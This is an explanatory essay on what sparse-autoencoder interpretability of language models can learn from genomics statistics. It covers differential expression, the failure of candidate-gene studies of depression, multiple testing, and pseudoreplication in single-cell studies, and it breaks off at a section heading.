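# What Interpretability Can Learn from Differential Expression and Gene Set Enrichment Statistics

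## Two searches through thousands of variables

Differential expression analysis is a family of statistical methods for finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions, such as a tumour and the healthy tissue beside it. Biologists often follow it with a gene set enrichment test, which checks whether the genes they found have something in common, for instance a role in cell division. The data are awkward for both methods because they cover about twenty thousand genes but often only a handful of samples.

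Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have more recently begun doing a similar search. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a language model's internal state in terms of tens of thousands of units, then look for the few units whose activity differs between two sets of texts. Genomics researchers have been doing this kind of search for much longer, and they published many false findings before they changed their methods. How much interpretability can learn from their experience depends on how similar the two searches are.

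### From tissue to a table of genes

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the number of RNA copies is the usual measure of how active, or "expressed", the gene is. *From bench to bytes*, a beginner's guide by Dawadi, Pokharel and colleagues (2025), describes how laboratories count these copies. They extract the RNA from a tissue sample, convert it into DNA, which is more stable, and put it through a machine that reads millions of short fragments. Software then matches each fragment to the gene it came from. For ordinary purposes, 20 to 30 million of these "reads" per sample are often enough.

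The result is a count matrix, a table with one row per sample, one column per gene and a number of reads in each entry. Geneticists usually put the genes in rows and the samples in columns. The list of genes is nearly settled. In *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025) merged the three main catalogues of human protein-coding genes and got 21,871 genes, of which 19,268 appear in all three.

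Raw counts can't be compared directly across samples, because a sample with more total reads has higher counts for nearly every gene. DESeq2, a widely used program, corrects for this by dividing each gene's count in a sample by that gene's average over all samples. It then divides all of the sample's counts by the median of these ratios. The correction works as long as the activity of most genes changes little between samples.

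Healthy people also differ from each other, so each condition needs several samples. Many laboratories treat three as the minimum, though Dawadi and colleagues warn that three is not always enough. Their worked example uses three samples each of normal colon, colorectal tumours and tumours that had spread to the liver.

### From text to a table of latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called the activation vector. The usual reason for not searching this vector number by number is that a single neuron tends to encode many concepts, which makes its activity hard to read (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). An SAE replaces the vector with a longer one whose entries are called latents. Only a few latents are active on any one token.

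Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two halves of the network as follows. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ of one token into latent activations $a$:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping $a$ sparse. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero. Some designs enforce sparsity by penalising the total size of the latent activations, others by keeping only the $k$ largest. Each latent has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the model's activation space, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus a constant. If a latent's activity follows a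 recognisable pattern, such as text about dogs, researchers take the latent to represent that pattern and speak of a "feature".

The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 latents. An earlier forum post by the same group, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, reports that 121 are active on average. Each layer of a model can have its own SAE, so the total can be much larger. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used 26 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's small models, with 425,984 latents in total.

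All this happens token by token, and a document may have hundreds of tokens. To get a single row per document, Jiang and colleagues pool: for each latent they keep the largest activation it reaches anywhere in the text,

$$v_i = \max_t \, a_i(t).$$

A latent with activations of 0, 0, 3.1 and 0.4 on a four-token text gets the value 3.1, its maximum. Repeating this for every latent and every text gives a table of texts by latents. Llama 3.3 70B serves only as a "reader" in this toolkit, so another model or a person can write the texts.

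### One procedure for both

The invented table below could come from either field. The rows could be mice, with group A on a drug and group B without it, and the columns could be genes. Or the rows could be answers from two chatbots, and the columns could be latents.

| | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| A2 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| A3 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
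| B2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| B3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| **Mean of A** | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| **Mean of B** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **Difference** | 6 | 7 | 0 | −3 |

The procedure is to compute a difference for each column, rank the columns by it, and interpret the top ones. When the columns are latents, this is called contrastive selection. Here V2 ranks first with a difference of 7, and V1 ranks second with 6. The difference is an effect size, which measures how large a contrast is, regardless of how confident we are in it. Biologists prefer to express the contrast as a log2 fold change, a ratio on a logarithmic scale where a doubling counts as 1. V1 is three times as high in A as in B, so its log2 fold change is about 1.6. V2 is eight times as high, so its log2 fold change is 3.

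V2 leads because of one row, A1, and scoring rules differ in how they treat such a column. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes two existing ways of choosing latents. One takes the difference in means and keeps the latents with the largest and smallest values. The other divides the absolute difference by the sum of the two groups' variances. Under the second rule, V1 scores 6/(1 + 1) = 3, V4 scores 1.5 and V2 scores only 7/(109 + 1), or 0.06, so V2 drops from first place to third. Jiang and colleagues instead use the share of documents in which a latent activates at all, which suits data where most entries are zero.

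A biologist would also want to know how easily differences of this size arise by chance. The null hypothesis for a column is that the group labels are unrelated to the values. If that is true, all 20 ways of splitting the six rows into two labeled groups of three are equally likely. For V1, only the actual split and the same split with the labels swapped produce a difference of 6 or more in either direction. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, so for V1 it is 2/20, or 0.1. It is also 0.1 for V4, 0.3 for V2 and 1 for V3. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

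The calculation treats each row as a replicate, an independent unit of observation such as a different mouse or an independently sampled document. With three replicates on each side, reshuffling cannot give a p-value below 0.1. DESeq2 can go lower with the same number of replicates because it assumes a particular distribution for the counts and estimates each gene's variability partly from the other genes. It also adjusts the p-values for the thousands of tests in one experiment to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Work on latents can skip significance testing. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which presents a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes contrastive methods that select the latents with the largest differences in average activation as candidates.

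The last step is to interpret the variable that the search selects. A biologist can look up a gene by name and usually find a literature on it, but a latent has only a number, so researchers use automatic interpretation, in which a language model writes the description. Jiang and colleagues give the model ten random phrases on which the latent activates and ten on which it does not, and ask for a label that captures the difference. Peng and colleagues explain that one can score a label by having a language model mark which texts in a fresh batch contain the concept, and then comparing its marks with the latent's real activations.

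Researchers can also check a candidate by interfering with it. In steering, they add the latent's direction $d$ to the model's hidden state $h$ while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Ablation removes whatever the latent was contributing. In one case from the Qwen Team, a model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by activation on the faulty answer, found a strongly active one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. The biological counterpart is to silence a gene. Dawadi and colleagues suggest that if the cancer gene MYC is more active in tumours than in normal tissue, a laboratory can turn it down with CRISPR or small interfering RNA (siRNA) and see whether the tumour cells multiply more slowly.

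### Why search language models this way

Language model developers have more training data and model outputs than they can read. Jiang and colleagues built their toolkit to analyze this text, and their "dataset diffing" is contrastive selection followed by a labelling step. They first tested it where they knew the answer, using chatbot responses that a model had rewritten in a given tone and film descriptions from a given genre. GPT-5 graded how well the five highest-ranking latents matched the known tone or genre, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.8 for tones and 0.75 for genres.

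The individual results are more uneven than those averages suggest. For "casual", the top latent had a label about slang and informal speech. For "organized", the forum post lists two latents about question-and-answer formats and then one about the Qt software framework and other technology terms beginning with Q, presumably because the letter appeared so often in the rewritten answers.

In real data, the true differences aren't known in advance. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4 with nine other frontier models of the time on 1,000 chat prompts, relabelled the 200 top latents and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checked every response for each proposed property. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than the other models, by 20 percentage points. The multi-model comparisons used 3.5 million tokens, while two pipelines that relied on language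 models alone used 25.3 and 27.5 million. The SAE method used fewer mainly because each text goes through the SAE only once, and its row is reused in every later comparison. With only two models to compare, it used roughly half as many tokens as the rival pipelines. Jiang and colleagues designed those pipelines themselves, so a better rival might narrow the gap.

Their most striking finding came from a related search for latents that occur together. In the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred alongside latents for "hope" in the answers, because of a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", at the end of worked solutions. The group then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to produce the phrase. Multi-part problems with a character in them triggered it, even in some coding questions.

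These results contrast with a run of bad news about SAEs. Peng and colleagues recount that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the model's raw activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a latent. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs a lower priority.

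Peng and colleagues reconcile the two by distinguishing tasks that start with a known concept from tasks that look for unknown ones. In the failed tasks, the researcher specifies a concept and the SAE has to detect it or act on it. Other methods do this well, and a classifier on latents is at a disadvantage because the SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original vector. In the successful tasks, the SAE produces the concepts. For example, a researcher may want to know which properties of a headline attract readers but have no list of candidates, and an SAE supplies one. Unreliable latents matter less here because the researcher can test the resulting hypotheses directly against the data.

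The argument is plausible, but the distinction between the two kinds of task has become less clear since the first negative results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labelled datasets instead of a language model's descriptions to label latents, and got much stronger steering than Wu and colleagues had, though still slightly weaker than prompting. Peng and colleagues now concede that SAEs may yet be useful for known concepts too. One of their two main examples of discovery, the headline study, is their own earlier work. The other, the toolkit, is better support because it comes from a different group that includes Neel Nanda, a co-author of the negative study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

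### How the two settings differ

The cost of samples has long kept gene experiments small. In *Increasing usable reads in RNA-seq protocols*, Pförtner, Briem and colleagues (2026) refer to "the notorious N = 3 per condition" and put the cost of a sample ten years ago at around $200. Sequencing one now costs $10 to $20, plus $60 to $164 for a commercial preparation kit. In *Seq-ing answers*, Parrish and Holland (2025) estimate that the whole clinical process, from slicing the tissue to analysing the data, costs a few hundred dollars per sample and takes 7 to 10 days. With a published SAE, adding another text takes one pass through the reader model.

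| | Gene expression | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variables | About 20,000 protein-coding genes | 32K to 128K per layer in Qwen-Scope |
| Cost of one more sample | Roughly $70 to $180 with a commercial kit | Computing time for one text |
| Fixed or learned variables | Fixed by the genome, with some 2,600 genes in dispute | Learned, so another training run gives a different set |
| Ease of intervention | Laboratory work on living cells | Adding or subtracting a vector while the model runs |

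## Candidate-gene studies and why they failed to replicate

In the 1990s, geneticists could not afford to search the whole genome for the causes of a disease. They could measure only a handful of variants, which are places where the DNA sequence differs between people, in a few hundred volunteers, so they had to guess which variants to measure. In a candidate-gene study, the researcher picks a gene whose known biology suggests a role in the disease, then checks whether people with one version of it fall ill more often than people with another. These studies compare inherited DNA rather than gene activity, but like studies of gene activity, they try to find a few relevant variables among thousands.

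Depression is a well-documented case. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (Flint and Kendler, 2014) reported that researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with it, in a literature of more than 1,500 articles, and found little convincing support for any of the genes.

### The serotonin transporter

The favourite candidate was SLC6A4, the gene for a protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells after they release it. Many antidepressants work on this protein, so the gene was an obvious one to study. The stretch of DNA that controls it comes in a short and a long version, and the short one makes the gene less active. The two versions are common and easy to tell apart in the laboratory.

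Early studies disagreed about whether people with the short version of the gene were more often depressed. Caspi, Sugden and colleagues proposed in *Influence of life stress on depression* (2003) that the short version matters only under stress. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one variable depends on another. Other findings supported this idea. Mice without a working copy of the gene were more fearful than other mice, but only under stress. Macaques with the short version had weaker serotonin function if they had grown up in stressful conditions. In brain scans, people with the short version reacted more strongly to frightening images.

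The group tested the idea on 847 members of a New Zealand birth cohort, whom researchers had followed since early childhood. They counted each person's stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26, such as losing a job or a home, and assessed depression at 26. Among people with four or more such events, 33% of those with a short copy had become depressed, against 17% of those with two long copies. The p-value for the interaction was 0.02 for self-reported symptoms, 0.056 for a diagnosis and 0.01 for symptoms that friends or relatives described. The group also checked for the effect in reverse and found that the events did not "predict" depression from before they happened. But few people had that many events, and the 17% corresponds to about five people out of 29.

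Other researchers had cited the paper more than 8,000 times by 2018, and many tried to repeat the result. Their findings conflicted, and so did the meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* recounts that the first two meta-analyses covered 5 and 14 studies and found no interaction. Karg and colleagues (2011) then pooled 54 studies and found strong evidence for an interaction. Sharpley and colleagues (2014) pooled 81 and got a p-value below one in a million.

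Taylor and Munafò (2016), in *Triangulating meta-analyses*, traced the disagreement between the meta-analyses to which studies they included and how they combined the results. The first two included only studies that closely matched the original. Karg and colleagues included studies of many kinds of stress and many mood-related outcomes. These studies reported their results in incompatible ways, so Karg and colleagues combined p-values instead of effect sizes. A combined p-value tests whether the null hypothesis is true in *every* study, so a few strong results can make it significant even if most studies found nothing.

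Taylor and Munafò then examined the p-values of 23 significant studies from Karg's collection. If an effect is real, significant p-values should cluster near zero. The p-values clustered there only weakly, and the pattern depended on the few smallest values. The studies' estimated average power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists, was 17%. Taylor and Munafò found no sign of selective publication, but they considered their results tentative.

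Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues (2013) tried to settle the matter by publishing their analysis plan in advance, in *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, and working with the groups that held the original data. Moffitt and Caspi, two of the original researchers, objected to the plan's exclusion of studies with fewer than 300 participants in *Bias in a protocol for a meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression* (2014). The results came out in 2018. According to the umbrella review *The serotonin theory of depression*, the main analysis covered 21,135 people and found an odds ratio for the interaction of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21), where 1 means no effect. Yet a conventional meta-analysis from the same year, by Bleys and colleagues, covered 51,449 participants and found an odds ratio of 1.18, with an interval that excluded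 1. Pooling published studies could not resolve the dispute, because it also pools any biases in those studies.

### Eighteen candidates in large samples

*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) tested 18 genes that researchers had studied for depression at least ten times, using new data instead of the published results. Most of the data came from the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers, and from an international collection of depression studies. The samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people.

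For 16 of the genes, most earlier work had focused on a single variant. The group tested each variant against eight measures of depression, both alone and in combination with stresses such as childhood abuse and poverty. They preregistered the main analyses and set a lenient significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which corrects for the number of variants but not for the number of outcomes.

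One of the 128 direct tests passed. A variant in the gene COMT lowered the score for current symptoms by 1.7% per copy, with a p-value of 0.002. At the threshold for passing, chance alone would produce an average of 0.4 hits in 128 tests, so one hit is unsurprising. None of the 512 interaction tests passed. For the serotonin transporter, the smallest of the 32 interaction p-values was 0.041, which would have counted as a positive finding in a study that reported only that test.

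The group also tested all common variants in and around each gene. Only DRD2, a dopamine receptor gene, showed an effect, and only in the international data. As a set, the 18 candidates were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

Defenders of the candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely. Border and colleagues simulated this problem and found that they would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for small studies to find, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records had been assigned at random. Their data were also good enough to show that childhood trauma raises the odds of depression by about 66%, with a p-value of around $10^{-225}$.

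Genes still matter for depression. Twin studies attribute about 37% of the variation in risk to them. Matthew Keller, the study's senior author, explains in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) that very many variants contribute, each with a minuscule effect.

### How much a positive result is worth

A threshold of 0.05 means that 5% of tests come out positive when there is no effect. The share of *positive results* that are false can be far higher, because it also depends on how many of the tested candidates are real. If a fraction $\pi$ of them are real and the threshold is $\alpha$, then

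$$\text{share of positives that are true} = \frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

Suppose that 1 candidate gene in 1,000 is truly associated with the trait, the power is 0.2 and the significance threshold is 0.05. Testing all 1,000 gives, on average, 0.2 true positives and 999 × 0.05 = 49.95 false ones, so about 0.4% of the positives are true.

The same calculation is simpler with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by power/$\alpha$, here 0.2/0.05 = 4. This raises a candidate with even odds to a probability of 80%, but one that started at 1 in 1,000 to only about 0.4%.

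Geneticists now usually require a p-value below $5 \times 10^{-8}$ when they search the whole genome, which is 0.05 divided by a million tests. If the power stays at 0.2, the 999 false candidates produce only 0.00005 false positives on average, and more than 99.9% of the positives are true. But keeping the power at 0.2 takes about 17 times as many participants. If the sample stays the same size, the power falls to about 7 in a million, so positives are extremely rare and only about 13% of them are true.

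The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and for depression it may be too low. Flint and Kendler cite estimates that thousands of variants contribute, so a gene picked at random has a fair chance of having a small effect. But the old studies are still unreliable, because small samples rarely detect such small effects. Border and colleagues calculate that detecting the strongest single signal in a 2018 search with 80% power would take about 34,100 people, even at the 0.05 threshold. The median study of gene–environment interactions from 2000 to 2009 had 345. At that size, the power to detect the same signal would be about 6%, barely more than the 5% rate of false positives, so a positive result would multiply the odds of a real association by only 1.2.

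### More than one chance to succeed

These calculations assume one test per candidate, but as *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* points out, researchers can often define the gene, the environment and the outcome in several ways. Someone with three measures of depression, two ways of grouping the gene's versions, and the option of analysing men, women or everyone has 18 possible tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{18}$, or 60%. The real figure is lower because the tests overlap, but it is still well above 5%. This can happen without any cheating, because a researcher who sees an effect only in women can easily think of a reason for it afterwards.

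Testing for interactions adds many more options, since researchers can choose any kind of stress. *Financial difficulties but not other types of recent negative life events* reports a strong interaction between the serotonin transporter gene and money problems. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* pools 22 studies and finds an interaction with chronic stress but not acute stress. After more than 80 studies, *5-HTTLPR and use of antidepressants after colorectal cancer* still listed sex, age, type of stress and type of depression as factors the effect might depend on. Any of these could be right, but each new condition makes the original hypothesis harder to refute, and a failed replication becomes a reason to try another subgroup.

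Publication then favors significant results. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 gene–environment studies in which 96% of new findings were significant but only 27% of replication attempts were. The failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment*, a review of 315 papers, found that about 70% used samples that had appeared in other reports, so a new paper may not contain new data.

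### What geneticists changed

The main reform was to stop guessing which genes mattered. A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands or millions of variants, most of which have no proposed link to the trait, and applies the strict threshold to all of them. Flint and Kendler describe the usual design, in which researchers screen the whole genome in a discovery sample and then test the most strongly associated variants in an independent one.

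Genome-wide studies of depression at first found almost nothing. Flint and Kendler reviewed nine, the largest with 9,240 patients, and found no robust result. One group had reported a significant variant near the gene SLC6A15 after a first screen of 353 patients. Its odds ratio dropped from 2.84 in the first sample to about 1.3 in the larger follow-up, as often happens when researchers pick out an effect because it is extreme. No other genome-wide study detected the association, and Flint and Kendler thought it was probably false.

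Research groups had to share data to get larger samples. Wray and colleagues (2018), working with the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium and its partners, combined data from 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without, and found 44 regions of the genome that passed the threshold. These results hold up better than the candidates did. When Border and colleagues tested 16 of the consortium's top variants in UK Biobank data, three passed their threshold of 0.003, which was within the range of two to seven they had expected for such small effects.

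Journals also began to make replication a condition of publication. In 2012, *Behavior Genetics* announced that it would normally accept a new candidate-gene claim only if the same paper included a well-powered replication or the result reached genome-wide significance after correction for every outcome and subgroup. A replication at the 0.05 threshold is not enough for an unlikely candidate. With 80% power, it multiplies the odds that the association is real by 16, which would raise the probability for the 1-in-1,000 candidate from 0.4% to only about 6%.

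Candidate-gene studies have not disappeared. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) found 141 from 2012 to 2019. The studies reported significant results for 172 variants, and for 13 of these, at least two studies confirmed the result. About 69% of the studies did not describe a power calculation. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (Chmiel and Kopańska, 2026) also found mixed results for candidate genes and exercise, with effects that typically appeared only in particular groups or settings.

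### When a candidate is worth testing

Some candidate genes do succeed. *Study debunks 'depression genes' hypotheses* (Medical Xpress, 2019) notes that individual genes have clear links to breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease. For Alzheimer's, the gene is APOE. By the time researchers compared patients with healthy people in 1993, family studies had already pointed to its region of chromosome 19, and laboratory work had shown that its protein binds to the amyloid that builds up in patients' brains. A link was therefore likely before the test, and the effect was large, with a single copy of the risky version roughly tripling the risk. APOE was also one of the 18 depression candidates, but Border and colleagues found no link between it and depression.

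Family studies had already linked inherited differences in the APOE region to Alzheimer's disease itself, whereas most depression genes were proposed because they do something important in the brain. That is true of thousands of genes and doesn't show that common variants in them make people ill.

Wong, Arathimos and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, tested 15 variants in the relevant genes in up to 386,769 people. Relaxin-3 is a signalling molecule in the brain, and it was a plausible candidate because interfering with it changes anxious and depressive behaviour in rodents. The group chose most of the variants because software predicted that they affect how the genes work. After correction for multiple tests, none was associated with depression or anxiety. The analysis did reproduce the associations of three variants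 from an earlier genome-wide study. Both studies used the UK Biobank, so this confirms that the analysis worked but is not an independent replication.

### One latent as "the feature for" a behaviour

Interpretability papers often present a single latent in much the same way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, described latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and for sycophantic praise in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. In later work, Anthropic researchers lowered the model's score on a test of social bias by strengthening a latent labelled "Neutrality and impartiality".

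A researcher looking for such a latent has many choices. Suppose the model has 32 layers and each has SAEs of two sizes. The researcher can pool activations by their maximum or their mean, rank latents by the raw difference or by one scaled for variance, and use any of three datasets. That makes 32 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 768 possible analyses, before anyone chooses the steering strength or the prompts for the demonstration. Many of them would give similar answers, since neighbouring layers carry much of the same information. But researchers who present one latent from one layer rarely report how many others they looked at.

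In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results using Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used a published set of 32 SAEs, one per layer, with 32,768 latents each. This gives 1,048,576 latents in total, close to the million tests that the genome-wide significance threshold corrects for.

The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese, though it missed some, such as "ristretto". The group wrote 16 sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, and the latent's activation rose with each level. Steering also worked, changing the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Some more abstract latents also behaved as their labels suggested, including one for grief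 and regret and another for hypothetical phrases such as "would have". Latents in the middle layers were the easiest to steer with.

Other latents did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". When the group suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent for Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals". Some supposed "reasoning features" similarly respond to particular words. A latent labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

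It was also hard to say which latent was *the* coffee feature. Over 150 latents across the model had "coffee" in their labels, five of them in layer 18. For each of those five, the group chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. Only two of the five latents responded most strongly to their own terms. Three latents in different layers had identical labels but responded to different words and had different effects when the group steered with them.

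The results also depended on steering strength. A latent about coffee and health changed the margarita to coffee at a strength of 5 and to hot tea at 6, and at 8 the model's grammar began to break down. A latent for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A researcher who tries several strengths and shows the best one has the same freedom as a geneticist choosing among several subgroups.

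These examples don't show how often such failures occur. Ronge and colleagues lacked the resources for a representative sample, and they picked their cases by hand, as they suspect others do with successes. They used short continuations and a fixed random seed, so some oddities, such as the detour through soccer, may be due to chance. Their SAEs were far smaller than Anthropic's largest, which had about 34 million latents. A bigger dictionary might separate coffee from coffins, but in Anthropic's work one latent for San Francisco became eleven in the largest dictionary, which makes it harder to single one out.

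The parallel with candidate genes is therefore only partial. The serotonin transporter's effect disappeared in large samples, whereas the coffee latent does respond to coffee and change what the model writes, as anyone with the model can check. The demonstrations don't show how far the label can be trusted on other text, or whether a different latent would have done just as well. Border and colleagues answered a similar question by comparing the candidates with all other genes. The equivalent for latents is to fix the latent, the steering strength and the measure of success in advance, then run the same test on new prompts and on many other latents.

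## What counts as an independent observation

Testing a latent on a thousand new prompts is a much easier test if the prompts are variations on ten sentences. Similarly, 200 tokens from one news article are weaker evidence about news articles than 200 tokens from 200 articles. Biologists faced the same problem when they began to measure gene expression in single cells.

### Thousands of cells from a few people

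Bulk sequencing measures the RNA of all the cells in a tissue sample together. Single-cell sequencing measures each cell separately, so a study of 48 people can have 80,000 rows of data instead of 48. Cells from one person tend to resemble each other because they share that person's genes and environment. Treating dependent measurements as independent replicates is called pseudoreplication, and many researchers did this by counting each cell as a replicate.

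Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, compared 40,775 cells from 43 people. In every cell type they examined, two cells from the same person were more alike than two cells from different people. They then simulated genes that did not differ between two groups of 20 people and counted how often each method found a difference at the 0.05 threshold.

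| Cells per person | False positives, each cell a replicate | False positives, mixed model | False positives, cells averaged per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 69% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 250 | 82% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 88% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The first method gets worse with more data because it assumes that every extra cell reduces the uncertainty. Extra cells improve the estimate of each person's average, but they don't reduce the variation between people. The group also tried the common shortcut of subtracting each person's typical expression level and then testing the cells as if they were independent, but the false positive rate was still between 61% and 84%.

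Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, studied the problem using 18 datasets in which a laboratory had sequenced the same kind of purified cells both in bulk and one by one. They took the bulk results as the ground truth and compared 14 single-cell methods against them, which together covered almost 90% of recent studies. The six methods that agreed best with the bulk results all summed the gene counts across each replicate's cells before testing, which is called pseudobulk.

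Two further experiments showed why. The six programs lost their advantage when the researchers ran them on individual cells, and again when the researchers added up random sets of cells instead of all the cells from one animal. Each random set contained cells from several animals, so the sets varied less than real animals do. In one dataset, this shuffling reduced the variance of 98.2% of genes, and small chance differences between the groups being compared then looked significant.

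The group also split untreated samples at random into fake "treatment" and "control" groups and looked for differences. The cell-level methods found hundreds of differentially expressed genes, although neither group had been treated. These genes passed enrichment tests for hundreds of categories, so they appeared to share biological functions. They were mostly the genes that varied most between replicates. In simulations, adding cells increased the number of false findings and adding replicates reduced it.

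Junttila, Smolander and Elo (2022), in *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions*, object that bulk tests defined the ground truth, which could favour pseudobulk methods because they use the same tests. This is a fair criticism of the ranking but not of the fake comparisons, which need no ground truth. Squair and colleagues also checked some genes under the microscope in mice with spinal cord injuries, and confirmed five of six that only the pseudobulk method had found and three of thirteen that only the cell-level method had found.

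### From 14,274 genes to 26

The first single-nucleus study of Alzheimer's disease, by Mathys and colleagues (2019), sequenced the RNA in about 80,000 cell nuclei from the brains of 48 people, half of whom had signs of the disease. Murphy, Fancy and Skene (2023) reanalyzed the same processed data in *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq*. Treating each nucleus as a separate observation gave 14,274 differentially expressed genes at a false discovery rate of 0.05, while first summing the RNA counts across each person's nuclei gave 26.

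The contrast is a little unfair to the original paper, which had reported 1,031 genes. Mathys and colleagues had noticed the danger and also required each gene to pass a patient-level test. But the number of genes they reported for each cell type was still almost perfectly correlated with the number of cells of that type, as expected if the cell count were driving the results. Murphy and colleagues then shuffled the patients between the two groups 100 times. The cell-level test still found large numbers of genes, again mostly in the cell types with the most cells.

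The two analyses gave similar fold changes for each gene, with a correlation of 0.87, but different levels of confidence in them. Pseudoreplication can therefore make p-values worthless while leaving a ranking by effect size fairly intact.

The list of 26 genes is uncertain too. When Murphy and colleagues also removed low-quality nuclei, they found 16 genes, and only two, NAMPT and PTPRG, were significant in the same cell type in both analyses. With 24 people in each group, a correct analysis probably misses many real differences.

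### Summing the cells or modelling them

Summing seems wasteful, and some statisticians prefer a mixed model, which keeps every cell but gives each person an offset of their own. In its simplest form, the expression $y_{ij}$ of a gene in cell $j$ of person $i$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \beta x_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 for patients and 0 for controls, $\beta$ is the difference between patients and controls, $b_i$ is the person's offset, and $e_{ij}$ is the variation between that person's cells. We fit the model to estimate how much the offsets vary, then use that estimate to test whether $\beta$ is larger than chance would produce.

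One argument for mixed models is that they can account for unequal cell numbers. An average over 20 cells is much noisier than one over 2,000. Zimmerman, Evans and Langefeld (2022) point out that the variance of the mixed model's estimate is never larger than that of the pseudobulk estimate, and that the two are equal only if everyone contributes the same number of cells. Mixed models can also test more complicated hypotheses. In the table above, mixed models have a false positive rate close to the intended 5%, whereas averaging gives about 2%, so averaging is stricter than necessary and may miss real effects.

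Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, adjusted the thresholds in a simulation so that every method had the same false positive rate. Pseudobulk by averaging then detected the most real differences. Zimmerman's group replied that someone with real data doesn't know which threshold would equalise the rates, but they accepted that the difference in power is small in practice. Junttila and colleagues compared 18 methods and found that pseudobulk generally did best, and that pseudobulk and mixed models were both far better than ignoring the subjects. Pseudobulk is also faster. It took minutes in Squair's tests, while the best mixed models took an average of 13.5 hours per cell type, even on reduced datasets.

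*Pseudobulk with proper offsets has the same statistical properties* (Lee and Han, 2024) shows that much of this dispute is about implementation details. If all of a person's cells belong to the same group, the equations for the individual cells add up to an equation for the person. A regression on the summed counts then gives practically the same estimate as a mixed model, as long as it adjusts for the total amount of RNA read from each person. This equivalence fails when one person's cells belong to different groups, as when an experimenter edits a gene in only some of them. Some laboratories run both methods. *Temporal single-cell atlas of full-length Huntington’s disease mouse model* reports correlations of at least 0.9 between the two methods' fold changes in well-sampled cell types, and much weaker agreement in a rare one.

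### Borrowing variance from other genes

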